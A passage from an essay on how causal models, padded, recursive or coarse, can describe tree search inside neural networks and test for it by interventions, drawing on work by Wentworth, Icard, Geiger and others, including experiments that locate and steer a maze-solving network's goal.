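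Unrolling by step also suits a network that uses the same units for LL on one input and RL on another. If the planner reaches each position at its third step, the units hold "the score at step 3" in both cases. The disadvantage is that an interchange intervention can then replace RL's score with LL's. To avoid that, we would have to copy the position along with its score.

Researchers have already compared unrolled programs with trained networks on simpler tasks. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) considers sequences in which the number of response tokens must match the number of demonstration tokens. One of its programs keeps a single count, which goes up during the demonstration and down during the response, and the program stops when the count reaches zero. Another program gives every token a value of 1 or −1 and adds them all up again at each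 step. Both programs stop at the same point, but after 20 tokens the first has one count to intervene on and the second has 20 separate values. Here too, hypotheses that predict the same behaviour can have different numbers of variables.

### What happens beyond the bound

Another objection is that a padded model doesn't cover searches larger than it allows for. Worse, it could give a wrong answer without warning. If we limit the model to a depth of one, it can't expand L on input B, so it scores L at 3 and predicts that the planner will go right, when the planner actually goes left.

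Software engineers have dealt with the same problem in programs with loops. Huang, Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Loop unrolling*, point out that one generally cannot tell from a program's text how many times a loop will run. They define a series of programs without loops, each of which allows one more pass than the last. If an input needs more passes than a program allows, that program does not apply to it. The whole series is equivalent to the loop, a result they checked with a proof assistant. They also warn against treating a shortened run as an approximation. In one of their examples, stopping early can leave a result further from the final answer than the starting value was.

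A padded model could follow the same policy by returning no prediction when its search is cut short. Bounded model checkers look for errors in a program by unrolling its loops up to a chosen limit. *CBMC* (2023) describes one that can detect when the limit cuts a loop short by adding a test at the end of each unrolled loop, which fails if the loop could have continued. In one example with an endless loop, the checker misses an error with a limit of one pass but finds it with a limit of two. If the tests pass, according to *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026), no run exceeds the limit and the checker's guarantee is unconditional for that program. If they fail, the guarantee holds only up to the limit. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) describes another checker that can find a sufficient limit by itself, starting from zero and adding one at a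 time until it finds an error, has unrolled every loop completely or runs out of resources.

The equivalent for search would be one more variable, which is true if any position at the maximum depth is still unsettled. An experimenter could raise the maximum depth until this variable is false on every input of interest. For a network that does a fixed amount of computation, such as a transformer with a fixed number of layers, some maximum depth must be sufficient.

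The limit has to be large enough for altered runs as well as ordinary ones. Bubble sort needs at most four rows to sort three items, so suppose we set the limit at four. Both 3, 2, 1 and 9, 8, 7 use all four. If we run the algorithm on 3, 2, 1 but copy in the first item of row 4 from the run on 9, 8, 7, row 4 changes from 1, 2, 3 to 7, 2, 3, and there is no fifth row in which to sort it.

We could try to avoid limits by allowing infinitely many variables, as the bubble sort model does. This works if each variable depends only on earlier ones. Ibeling and Icard build this condition into their models by giving every variable a time, counted in whole numbers from a first moment. The condition then guarantees that the model has exactly one solution. Bubble sort meets it because each row depends only on the rows before it.

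The backed-up value of a position depends on the values of positions further ahead, which depend on those of positions further ahead still. Peters and Halpern (2021) show in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* what can go wrong with an endless chain in which X1 = X2, X2 = X3 and so on. If the variables can be 0 or 1, the chain has two solutions, all 0 or all 1, although no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. A search with one legal move at each position and no settled positions would produce the same chain, with V in place of X. A padded model organised by position therefore needs a maximum depth. A model organised by step does not, because each step depends only on earlier ones. If the search never ends, that model never contains a choice.

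### The rule that every level shares

A search program applies the same few instructions at every level of the tree. In a padded model, V(L) and V(LL) are separate variables with separate mechanisms, and the definition of a causal model doesn't require those mechanisms to be alike. A model that took the highest value at eight levels and the average at the ninth would be equally valid. By writing out every level separately, padding seems to discard the most important fact about the algorithm, which is that it uses the same instructions throughout.

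Defenders of padding can reply that the way we specify the model still captures the fact. The repaired bubble sort model has infinitely many variables but only three rules, which refer to places and rows by number. Ibeling and Icard make this precise with what they call a computable model, in which a single program takes the name of any variable and the values of the others, and returns the value that the variable should have. They prove that such models are equivalent to a class of simulation programs. A padded model of search can be computable in this sense, and the same short program would then work for every depth.

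But the test for causal abstraction does not use this program. It compares values under interventions, and two very different networks could pass it equally well. One might reuse a single mechanism at every level, while the other has learned nine separate mechanisms, one for each level, that happen to agree. If we let each network run for longer than it did in training, the first might search ten moves ahead, but the second would have no mechanism for the tenth. A padded model with a depth of nine fits both networks and makes no prediction about the tenth move.

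Experimenters would have to test separately whether the levels of the search share a rule, for instance by altering the mechanism at one level and checking whether the others change too. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so if each level takes one time step, the levels must share their weights, which partly answers the question. In a network with separate weights in every layer, two layers may follow the same rule or may only give the same results on the inputs tested so far.

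## Second view: let the running computation create its variables

A padded model represents each level of a search separately, although the program uses the same few instructions at every level. A dynamic causal model contains those instructions, and running them creates the variables and the links between them. When the planner expands L on input B, the model gains variables for LL and LR, which it never has on input A.

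The best argument for this view starts from the fact that any description we write down is finite. In *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs*, Wentworth points out that a program with no limit on its running time still has a finite number of lines, so it has to use some of them repeatedly. Likewise, a small definition of an unbounded causal model has to reuse parts of itself. Wentworth's examples come from arithmetic and electronics, but a search with no set depth is also a clear case. On this view, the reuse is a causal fact about the planner, and a model that leaves it out is incomplete. The reuse is why a single change to the program would alter the search at every depth.

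### One small diagram, copied without end

Wentworth's standard example is the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. As a causal model that refers to itself, it has four variables:

- n is 4.
- The base result is 1.
- The recursive result is the result of a copy of this model in which n is one lower.
- The result is the base result if n is 0, and n times the recursive result otherwise.

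| Copy | n | Recursive result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifth | 0 | never computed | 1 |

Every copy has the same variables and links, so a drawing of the whole computation is one small diagram repeated, with each copy feeding the one before it. Wentworth calls such drawings DAGs with symmetry. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a diagram of causes and effects without loops, and the symmetry is the repetition.

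The diagram is infinite because every copy contains a variable that refers to a further copy. After n = 0 come n = −1, n = −2 and so on. The program still halts if it uses lazy evaluation, which means computing a value only when something needs it. In the fifth copy, where n = 0, the result is just the base result, so the program doesn't need the recursive result and never creates the copy with n = −1. But if we intervene to make the fifth copy act as if n were not 0, it needs the factorial of −1, which needs the factorial of −2, and the program runs forever.

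### Function calls as interventions

*Trace* describes a Python library, based on this idea, that Wentworth was building. It was meant to represent any computation in a form that an algorithm could simplify into a more abstract computation. The library stores a computation as a context, which is a list of names with a rule for each. The same name can occur in many contexts, so looking up a value means first finding the right context and then applying its rule for that name.

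The library calls a function by copying a context and replacing the rule for one of its names. For example, the factorial program copies its own context with n replaced by n − 1. Wentworth notes that an intervention changes a causal model in the same way, so a function call is an intervention on a copied context. A formalism that can copy its models and intervene on the copies therefore has most of what it needs for recursion, and Tavares and colleagues' language for causal reasoning formally defines the operation. Only the first context exists at the start, and the rest appear as one traces the result back to the values it depends on.

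Wentworth also argues that changing structure is ordinary in programming, because every conditional statement creates some. For example, the planner checks whether L is settled, and the result determines what V(L) depends on. A padded model links V(L) to every possible influence in every run and adds a rule for ignoring the ones that don't apply. Wentworth regards such special cases as hacks. However, the factorial program in *Trace* handles its conditional in much the same way. Its function always lists both branches as inputs, and lazy evaluation skips the unused one. In that example, the number of contexts is what changes from run to run.

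The library was a prototype, and Wentworth was still considering whether its interventions should mainly apply to the program or to the trace, the record of one run. The two can give very different results. If we set the result to 10 in the copy where n is 2, the trace changes in one place, and the factorial of 4 becomes 4 × 3 × 10 = 120. If we change the program so that it adds instead of multiplying, every copy changes, and the answer is 11. Interchange interventions are changes to a trace. Changing the program would test whether the levels share a rule, which a padded model does not specify.

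### Holding memory cells fixed

Icard's 2017 definition makes the same idea precise using a Turing machine, whose tape represents infinitely many variables, X1, X2 and so on, each holding a whole number. An intervention takes a program's code and returns the code of a new program, which first sets the chosen variables to the chosen values. Then, before each instruction, the new program checks whether the current cell belongs to one of those variables. If it does, the program carries out the instruction as usual but leaves the cell's contents unchanged. The rest of the program reads these values and may run for more or fewer steps than before.

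This also defines interventions on variables that the run has not reached. To set the score of LL to 7 on input A, we hold LL's cells at 7 from the start. The planner never reads them, so it still goes right. If we also make it expand L, it computes a score of 4 for LL but cannot overwrite the 7, so L is worth 7 and the planner goes left. It doesn't matter which of the two interventions we specify first.

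The approach works because every variable has an address on the tape before the program runs. Strictly speaking, then, the run brings Icard's variables into use rather than creating them. In one of his examples, a program draws a random number N of students taking an exam, then fills in a variable for each student from 1 to N. The variables for all other students keep the value 0, which he reads as "undefined". If five more students had come, five more variables would be in use. Icard remarks that N determines whether there is a student i at all, rather than affecting student i in the usual way. Similarly, "L is expanded" determines whether there is an LL, and Icard's 0 is very close to the empty value of a padded model.

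Holding a variable fixed for a whole run is also different from solving equations in which it has that value. Some combinations of "what if" claims can hold under one method but not the other, although Ibeling and Icard prove that models made of programs are equivalent to models made of equations under suitable restrictions.

### A race of unknown length

In Icard's race between the tortoise and the hare, the number of variables depends on chance. The hare jumps a quarter of the time, by 4 on average, so its average speed equals the tortoise's. It is certain to catch up eventually, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every race. A padded model of the race therefore needs infinitely many variables, or a limit that some races will exceed. Icard adds that if the tortoise were even slightly faster, the hare might never catch up.

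Icard gives the chance that the hare is level or ahead at time 2, written H2 ≥ T2, as about .36. If we hold the hare at position 1 at time 1, the chance falls to about .21. The tortoise is at 2 at time 1, so the race continues. The tortoise then moves to 3, and the hare has to jump by at least 2 to draw level or get ahead, which has a chance of 3/14.

The first figure is the sum of the hare's chances of catching up at time 1 (about .21) and at time 2 (about .14). When a race ends at time 1, the program never writes to H2 or T2. Both stay at 0, and since 0 ≥ 0, the race counts as one in which the hare has caught up. This is sensible if we are asking whether the hare has caught up by time 2. If we are asking whether it catches up at time 2, the chance is .14 without the intervention and .21 with it, so the intervention raises the chance instead of lowering it. Even when the run determines which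 variables exist, we still need a convention for variables it doesn't create.

In the race described earlier, which ended at time 3, the hare would have had a 3/14 chance of catching up at time 4 if it had not jumped at time 1. Icard calculates this figure with Judea Pearl's standard three-step method. First we restrict the program to runs that match the observed race, which fixes the random choices up to time 3. Then we set the hare's position at time 1 to 0. Finally we run the altered program, which creates the variables for time 4 as it runs.

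### The planner as a recursive model

Neither Wentworth nor Icard applies these methods to tree search, but the planner fits them well. A dynamic causal model of it needs a single context, with three rules for whatever position it receives:

- Whether the position is settled depends on the input.
- So does its quick score.
- Its value is the quick score if the position is settled. Otherwise, it is the highest value that copies of this context give for the positions one move further on.

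On input A, the model makes copies for L and R and stops. On input B, L is unsettled, so its copy makes two more, for LL and LR. Input C is the same as B except that LL is also unsettled, and the positions after it, LLL and LLR, score 2 and 4.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with a copy | L, R | L, R, LL, LR | L, R, LL, LR, LLL, LLR |
| Value of LL | none | 7 | 4 |
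| Value of LR | none | 1 | 1 |
| Value of L | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Value of R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choice in the recursive model | R | L | R |
| Choice in a two-level padded model | R | L | L |

The two-level padded model has no variables for LLL and LLR, so it uses LL's quick score of 7 and wrongly predicts that the planner will go left. A three-level model would get input C right, but it would be a new hypothesis, with mechanisms that experiments on the first two levels had not tested. The recursive model makes predictions about the third level from the start, which also makes it easier to refute. A network that had learned two separate levels of search and nothing deeper would go left on input C, contrary to the recursive model. That result would not refute a padded model that gives no prediction when its search is cut short.

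The recursive model has no empty values to copy, so it avoids an awkward result from the padded model. There, copying LL's empty value from A into the run on B made L worth 1, as if the move to LL were illegal. In the recursive model, to remove LL from the run on B, we have to make L settled so that the run never creates LL. L is then worth 3, and the planner goes right, as it does on A.

An experiment might be able to distinguish Wentworth's version from Icard's. Suppose we set the value of LL to 7 on input C. Under lazy evaluation, the planner no longer needs LLL or LLR, so it never creates them. Under Icard's definition, the planner still searches below LL but doesn't record the outcome. It goes left in both cases, but we should expect to find scores for LLL and LLR inside a network only under Icard's definition. Interchange interventions usually overwrite activity that a network has already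 computed, so Icard's definition seems the better guide to them.

### Finding causes and matching copies

Such general models make it harder to say what causes what. Icard calls one variable a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while we hold all the others fixed. In the XNOR circuit, we could check this by trying every combination of values. For programs in general, Icard proves that the question is only semi-decidable, which means a procedure can confirm every "yes" but may search forever when the answer is "no". The procedure tries all possible pairs of interventions, advancing many runs in turn so that an endless one doesn't hold up the others, and stops when it finds a pair that makes a difference.

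Even a better procedure could not always determine whether one variable is a direct cause of another. If a program computes a number from X1 and writes it to X2, then X1 is a direct cause of X2 unless the program writes the same number for every input. No method can determine this for every program.

This limit applies to programs as a class, and many individual programs are easy to analyse. If a search is certain to end and has finitely many positions and possible scores, we can settle the question by checking every case. But this relies on the same kind of bound that a padded model requires.

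Icard draws this simple race as two separate chains, one for the tortoise's places and one for the hare's, but his definition also implies links between them. Suppose we set the hare's place at time 1 to 5. If we set the tortoise's place at time 1 to 10, the race continues, and the hare's place at time 2 is at least 5. If we set the tortoise's place to 0 instead, the race is over, and the hare's place at time 2 stays at 0 because the program never writes it. The tortoise's place at time 1 is a direct cause of the hare's place at time 2 because it helps determine whether that variable comes into use. Such links matter most in a search, where one position's score can determine whether the planner examines another.

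Creating variables during the run also doesn't determine which ones correspond in different runs. Compare the factorials of 3 and 4. If we match copies by the order in which they appear, the second copy in the run for 3 has the result 2, and its match in the run for 4 has the result 6. Replacing the 2 with the 6 changes the answer for 3 from 6 to 18. If we instead match copies by their value of n, the copy with n = 2 has the result 2 in both runs, so replacing one result with the other changes nothing.

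If a planner calls itself once per position, we can at least name each copy by the chain of calls that led to it, much as Sumner and Zhang name the steps of a program. If a planner instead takes positions one at a time from a waiting list, it has no such chain, and we can only number its steps in order. The two planners could examine the same positions and still lead to different matches.

### Abstraction between models that create their variables

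To test a dynamic causal model against a network, we would need a definition of causal abstraction that allows the simple model to gain variables as it runs. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide one, although several recent papers supply parts of it.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) presents the most general recent theory. It treats models as diagrams built from components, and a diagram can use the same component any number of times, as a loop would. It also defines a stricter kind of abstraction, which matches each mechanism of the simple model with an arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one. Ordinary causal abstraction compares only the effects of interventions, so the stricter kind comes closer to testing whether a network follows the same rules as the algorithm. But a causal model in this theory has a fixed graph, and interventions cannot add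 or remove variables.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) lets the list of variables vary. It models traffic scenes with different numbers of cars, signals and pedestrians. The same mechanism determines whether each car brakes in every scene, however many signals and pedestrians affect that car. This is very close to using one rule for every position in a search tree. However, the objects and their relations must be specified before the model runs. For a planner, this would mean supplying the search tree in advance, even though the values computed during the search may determine which positions enter the tree.

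They also prove that, without further assumptions, observations of some scenes cannot determine how the model behaves in a scene with a different structure, even if all the scenes share a rule. Suppose one rule makes a car brake if any of its signals shows "walk" to pedestrians, and another makes it brake if an odd number of them do. With at most one signal per car, the rules always agree. With two signals that both show "walk" and nobody crossing, the chance of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, because the car does the opposite of what the rule prescribes a fifth of the time.

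Search rules can be ambiguous in the same way. If every expansion in an experiment produces two positions, "take the highest value" and "add the values and subtract the lowest" always give the same result. With three positions worth 3, 5 and 6, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 11. So the recursive model's prediction for input C depends both on the levels sharing a rule and on the model having the right one.

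Sharing a rule helps a great deal when the training scenes cover the relevant cases. Ejaz and Bareinboim trained neural networks that reuse one mechanism for all objects of a type, then used them to estimate how likely cars in a different scene were to brake if all the pedestrians in their path were crossing. The networks' errors were often about 100 times smaller than those of simpler methods. As the theory predicts, the networks did badly on a car with two signals after training on a scene where no car had more than one. Adding a second training scene restored their accuracy.

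In *Causal Process Models* (2025), the causal links form during the run. The models simulate physical objects such as billiard balls, and at each time step they determine which objects interact and how the resulting forces affect them. After an intervention, they recompute the links for every later step. Modeling a planner would require the same for positions, but the paper's method simulates a system and does not compare a simple model of it with a detailed one.

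Jenner's *Research agenda*, an older proposal, does concern abstraction, and it allows runs of any length. It describes a computation as a set of memory states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. An abstraction translates each memory state into a simpler one. It is consistent if taking a step and then translating gives the same simplified state as translating and then taking a simplified step. A simplified state could be a whole search tree and a step could be one expansion, so the tree could grow without any change to the definition. One of Jenner's own examples is a network that plays chess by a learned tree search.

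Jenner acknowledges a serious gap in the definition. Every step of the detailed computation has to match exactly one step of the simple one, but a network would probably need several steps for each expansion. The definition also translates whole states, so it does not by itself provide interventions on single variables, such as the value of LL.

For now, the practical way to test a recursive model is to write it out to some depth, which gives a padded model, and compare that with the network. This checks the recursive model's predictions for each level up to that depth, but not whether the network uses the same rule at every level.

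## Third view: model only the goal, the values and the choice

Padded models and dynamic causal models both give each position in a search its own variable. A coarse model leaves out the steps that produce the values and keeps only a few quantities, such as the planner's goal, the value it gives each available move and the move it chooses. The planner in the example scores LL on input B but not on input A. On both inputs, though, it has a goal, a value for L, a value for R and a choice. A causal model of these four quantities has the same variables in every run, so it needs neither empty values nor rules for creating variables.

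The case for stopping there is that these are usually the quantities we care about. To predict or prevent what a planner will do in a new situation, we need to know what it is trying to bring about and how its estimates affect its choice. Whether it looked at LL before LR matters much less. A coarse model also remains true if the planner expands positions in a different order, or skips those that can't affect the result, as long as the values come out the same. A padded model of one of these searches might be false of the others.

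### Dropping variables and merging them

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment can be broken down into three operations. One treats several values of a variable as one value. Coarse models depend on the other two, marginalization and variable merge, which reduce the number of variables.

Marginalization drops a variable and links its causes directly to its effects. If we drop the scores of LL and LR, the value of L depends directly on the input, and its mechanism is the whole search below L, treated as one function. We lose all interventions on the dropped variables, because the units that held them go into the alignment's leftover group. The coarse model therefore can't predict what happens if we set the score of LL to 2 in the middle of a run.

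A variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the combination of theirs. For example, a planner may keep a list of the positions it still has to expand. The list may hold two positions at one moment and fifty at another, but there is always one list. We could also merge everything the search finds into a single record, which would be "L 3, R 5" on input A and "LL 7, LR 1, L 7, R 5" on input B. The number of variables is then fixed and only the size of the value changes, which the definition of a causal model permits. Merging also helps when a network uses the same units for LL on one input and RL on another, because we can assign those units to the record.

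The drawback is that we can intervene only on the whole record. We can replace it with another record, but we can't set the entry for LL to 2 and let the search compute the other entries. An interventional could do this, since it can turn the old mechanism into one that produces the same record with one entry changed. But we would then need to name the entry, which brings back the problem of matching positions between runs.

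A merged variable can also include so much that testing it is pointless. If the record is all that determines the choice, copying it from the run on B into the run on A just makes the planner do what it did on B. Almost any network would pass this test if we copied a complete layer, because the later layers receive no other input.

The values of single moves allow a better test. Copying L's value between the runs on A and B changes the planner's choice in both. Suppose input D is the same as A except that R has a quick score of 8. Copying L's value of 7 from B into the run on D should not change the choice, because 8 beats 7. If the copied units held a decision to go left instead of a value, the network would go left on D as well.

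Some merged quantities make bad variables. The essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have different effects, so setting total cholesterol to a given level has no definite effect on heart disease. The combined value of all the planner's moves would have the same problem, since a total of 12 could mean 7 for L and 5 for R or the reverse. The value of L is a good variable if a 7 has the same effect however the planner arrived at it. But a 7 found by looking ahead might affect a network's choice more than a 7 from a quick score. A coarse model of that network would need another variable for how far it had looked ahead.

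### Finding an agent without modelling its search

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a coarse model to define agents and gives a procedure for finding them by experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

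| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes left | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | right |

The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and its utility, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the others. The choice's mechanism variable is the mouse's decision rule, and the other two are the probabilities 0.75 and 0.9. An experimenter changes one of these probabilities, gives the mouse enough trials to notice, and checks whether its decision rule changes, which it does for both probabilities.

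Next, the experimenter has to separate what the mouse wants from what is only a means to it. If finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off, so the mouse's response to the cheese's location passes this test. That response disappears only if the mouse's choice stops having effects. The procedure therefore labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. These include that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way agents can respond to.

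The graph doesn't represent looking ahead. A mouse that imagines both outcomes before moving has the same graph as one that has learned by trial and error that going right leads to a better outcome. The procedure can find an agent and its goal without a model of its search, but it can't determine whether the agent searches at all.

Under this view, a trained network may not count as an agent. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because a network with frozen weights generally can't adapt to new consequences of its actions. A planner might be an exception. If its input described those consequences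 and it planned accordingly, it would adapt within a single run.

Another of their examples is a learning system in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. When the model includes variables for the critic's estimates and their accuracy, the procedure finds two agents, one seeking a high rating from the critic and the other seeking accurate estimates. When the model includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the procedure finds one agent with an incentive to influence the state and the reward. They consider both graphs accurate, but the less detailed one makes it much easier to see what the whole system is trying to influence. This is good evidence that extra detail can make a goal harder to see. They also warn that the level of detail may determine whether the procedure finds agents. If the real utility is missing from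 the model, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead.

*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* objects that this approach assumes someone has already found convenient variables. For a trained network, we start with only an enormous graph of arithmetic operations. By the essay's standard, a coarse model would be acceptable only if it correctly predicted the effects of interventions on that graph. Causal abstraction builds on this condition, which can rule out bad variables but doesn't help us find good ones.

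### Changing the goal of a search

If a planner's goal is a separate variable, we may be able to change it and leave the rest of the planner alone. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests doing this to AI systems. The proposal assumes that a trained system contains a general-purpose search and represents concepts similar enough to ours for one of them to serve as the new goal. We would find the search and the concept, then make the concept the search's goal. This would solve the problem of a system learning a different goal from the one its training was meant to produce, but we would still have to choose the right goal.

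A search that solves a problem by breaking it into smaller ones has a goal for each smaller problem. Wentworth would replace only the goal of the outermost search, which would still set its own sub-goals. A coarse model with one goal variable represents exactly the goal that Wentworth would replace.

A commenter under the essay objected that efficient searches rely on knowledge that is useful for only one goal. If we wanted the chess program Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, instead of winning, its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. In another exchange, Wentworth argued that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a helpful guide to any destination. Both kinds of knowledge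 exist, so we would need experiments to find out how far we can redirect a particular network.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

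They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. They replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze, which is an interchange intervention on the goal. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the cheese often leaves the best move unchanged, so the 40% isn't an accuracy score. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

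They could also redirect the network by hand. Setting one number in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Redirection was harder for targets far from the route to the top right corner.

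These results don't fit a coarse model with a single goal, because the network has at least two, and which one it pursues depends on the maze. Three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate. The goals also didn't behave like variables that can simply be raised or lowered. Mini and colleagues calculated how the presence of cheese changes the network's activity. Subtracting this change made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

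They located a goal without determining how the network finds its way, so the experiment supports the claim that we can study goals separately, but it is not evidence that the network searches. They described adding vectors to a network's activity as a newly emerging technique. It is now known as activation steering, and Geiger and colleagues analyse it as a form of causal abstraction. Researchers have since looked for plans as well as goals in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

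### Could a table of stored answers pass?

The main objection to coarse models is that they may fit systems that don't plan. Geiger and colleagues point out that any behaviour fits a causal model in which the input directly determines the output. Both a search and a table that lists the right move for every input fit this two-variable model. We can't distinguish them by their final choices alone, however many inputs we try.

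A coarse model with values for L and R is harder to fit. A table of moves fails the test on inputs A and D because it has no value for L that we could copy from one run to another. But a system could instead look up the values of L and R in a table that covers every input, then take the higher one. Copying the 7 into the run on A would then make the system go left, and copying it into the run on D would make no difference, just as with a search.

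If we change input B so that LL scores 2 instead of 7, L should be worth 2, because LR scores only 1. R is worth 5, so the planner should now go right. The coarse model predicts this even though it has no variable for LL, because its mechanism for L covers every input. A table would predict it only if it had a row for the altered input.

A complete table quickly becomes too large to store as the tree grows. If the scores of L, R, LL and LR can each be any whole number from 1 to 10, and L can be settled or unsettled, the table needs 2 × 10⁴ = 20,000 rows. A tree with four moves at each position and a depth of nine has 262,144 leaves. If their scores could vary independently in the same way, the table would need 10^262,144 rows. Real games have fewer combinations because the scores are related, but usually still far too many to store. Passing tests on many new inputs is strong evidence against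 a simple table. It is weaker evidence for a search, since a network might have learned to estimate the value of L directly from patterns in the position.

Changing the input can also show which positions a planner doesn't evaluate. On input A, L is settled, so the planner never scores LL. If we alter A so that LL would score 9, the planner should still go right, whereas a system that used L's true value would go left. By changing one later position at a time, we could map which ones affect the planner's value for L. If the positions that have no effect match the ones a particular search would skip, that would be hard to explain unless the network runs that search or has learned to imitate a planner that skips the same positions.

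We can also test a system by reversing its goal, so that it aims for the lowest score. On input B, a search would now value L at 1, the lower of 7 and 1, and go left. The table still lists values for the old goal, 7 for L and 5 for R, so a system that picks the lower of these would go right. On input A, both systems would go left, since 3 is lower than 5. Stockfish's endgame table has the same problem. A table could pass the test by listing values for both goals, but it would need twice as many rows, and more for each further goal.

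The most direct test of whether the network searches is to keep input B fixed and set the score of LL to 2 inside the network. In a search, this lowers the value of L to 2 and makes the planner go right. A system that looks up the value of L has no score for LL to change. The coarse model leaves out LL, so it can't represent this test. We may not need the test if we only want to predict or redirect behaviour. To claim that the network searches, we would have to add at least some inner variables back to the model, and could start with those for a single expansion.

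### Goals and moves that vary in number

Even a coarse model may not have a fixed list of variables. A planner might have two moves available on one input and thirty on another, so the number of values it compares would also change.

Decision theorists have long faced this problem with influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities. In *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011) describe a company that can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none. It can first test the advanced reactor's components, and if the results are bad, the regulator won't license that design. To represent this in an ordinary diagram, modelers add a "no result" value for when the company skips the test, and give the forbidden option a hugely negative utility. The diagram then covers 144 combinations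 of events and decisions, of which only 21 can occur.

For a planner, "no result" corresponds to an empty value, which the planner always ignores. This is safer than giving illegal moves a hugely negative utility. That utility stops the planner from choosing illegal moves when it picks the highest value, but if we reverse the goal so that it picks the lowest value, it will choose illegal moves first.

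Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems*, distinguish variables whose options differ from variables that may not occur at all. A planner's choice is a variable whose options differ, while the values of its moves are variables that may not occur. Their diagrams attach a condition to a variable to specify when it is included. In their example, Joe is deciding how to spend an evening, and if he goes to a night club, the diagram leaves out how much he would like the television programme. They argue that giving unused variables extra values hides the structure of the problem and usually makes it slower to solve. Yet they add a "no decision" value for the choice of film and the choice of menu, because Joe's satisfaction depends on both and he never makes both choices in one evening. Their diagram also has to list every variable that could occur.

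A coarse model may thus need some padding, but far less than a model of the whole search. If each position allows at most four moves, the coarse model needs four values for the first move, while a model of a search tree nine moves deep needs 349,525 positions. Alternatively, we could combine the first moves and their values into a single list, which exists on every input. To change one move's value, we would then have to identify that move in the list, but this is easier than identifying positions deep in a tree because the first moves are usually visible in the input.

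Goals are harder to list. We could model the maze network's two goals as two fixed variables, with a rule for which one it follows. But a planner that sets itself sub-goals might have three on one input and none on another, and they might not correspond to anything visible in the input. We can't intervene on the sub-goals if we keep only the outermost goal, but if we include them, we need a way to match them between runs, as we do for the positions in a search tree.

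## Whether equations and programs answer "what if" questions alike

Padded models and dynamic causal models both include the search steps that a coarse model leaves out, but a padded model describes them with equations and a dynamic causal model with a program. Equations and programs predict the same effects of interventions only under certain conditions, and some ordinary search programs don't meet those conditions, so the choice between them is more than a matter of convenience.

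### Two neighbours who look only once

Icard gives an example in which equations and programs disagree. If Alf were in trouble, his neighbours Bea and Cam would each want to help, but not if the other was already going. Each looks once to see what the other is doing, then gets ready and goes without looking again. Icard's program has five variables: A (Alf is in trouble), B (Bea goes to help), C (Cam goes to help), D (Bea intends to help) and E (Cam intends to help). All five start at 0.

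| Line of the program | If we set A to 1 | If we set A and B to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1 | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| If A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1 | E becomes 1 | E stays at 0 |
| Set B to D | B becomes 1 | B stays at 1 |
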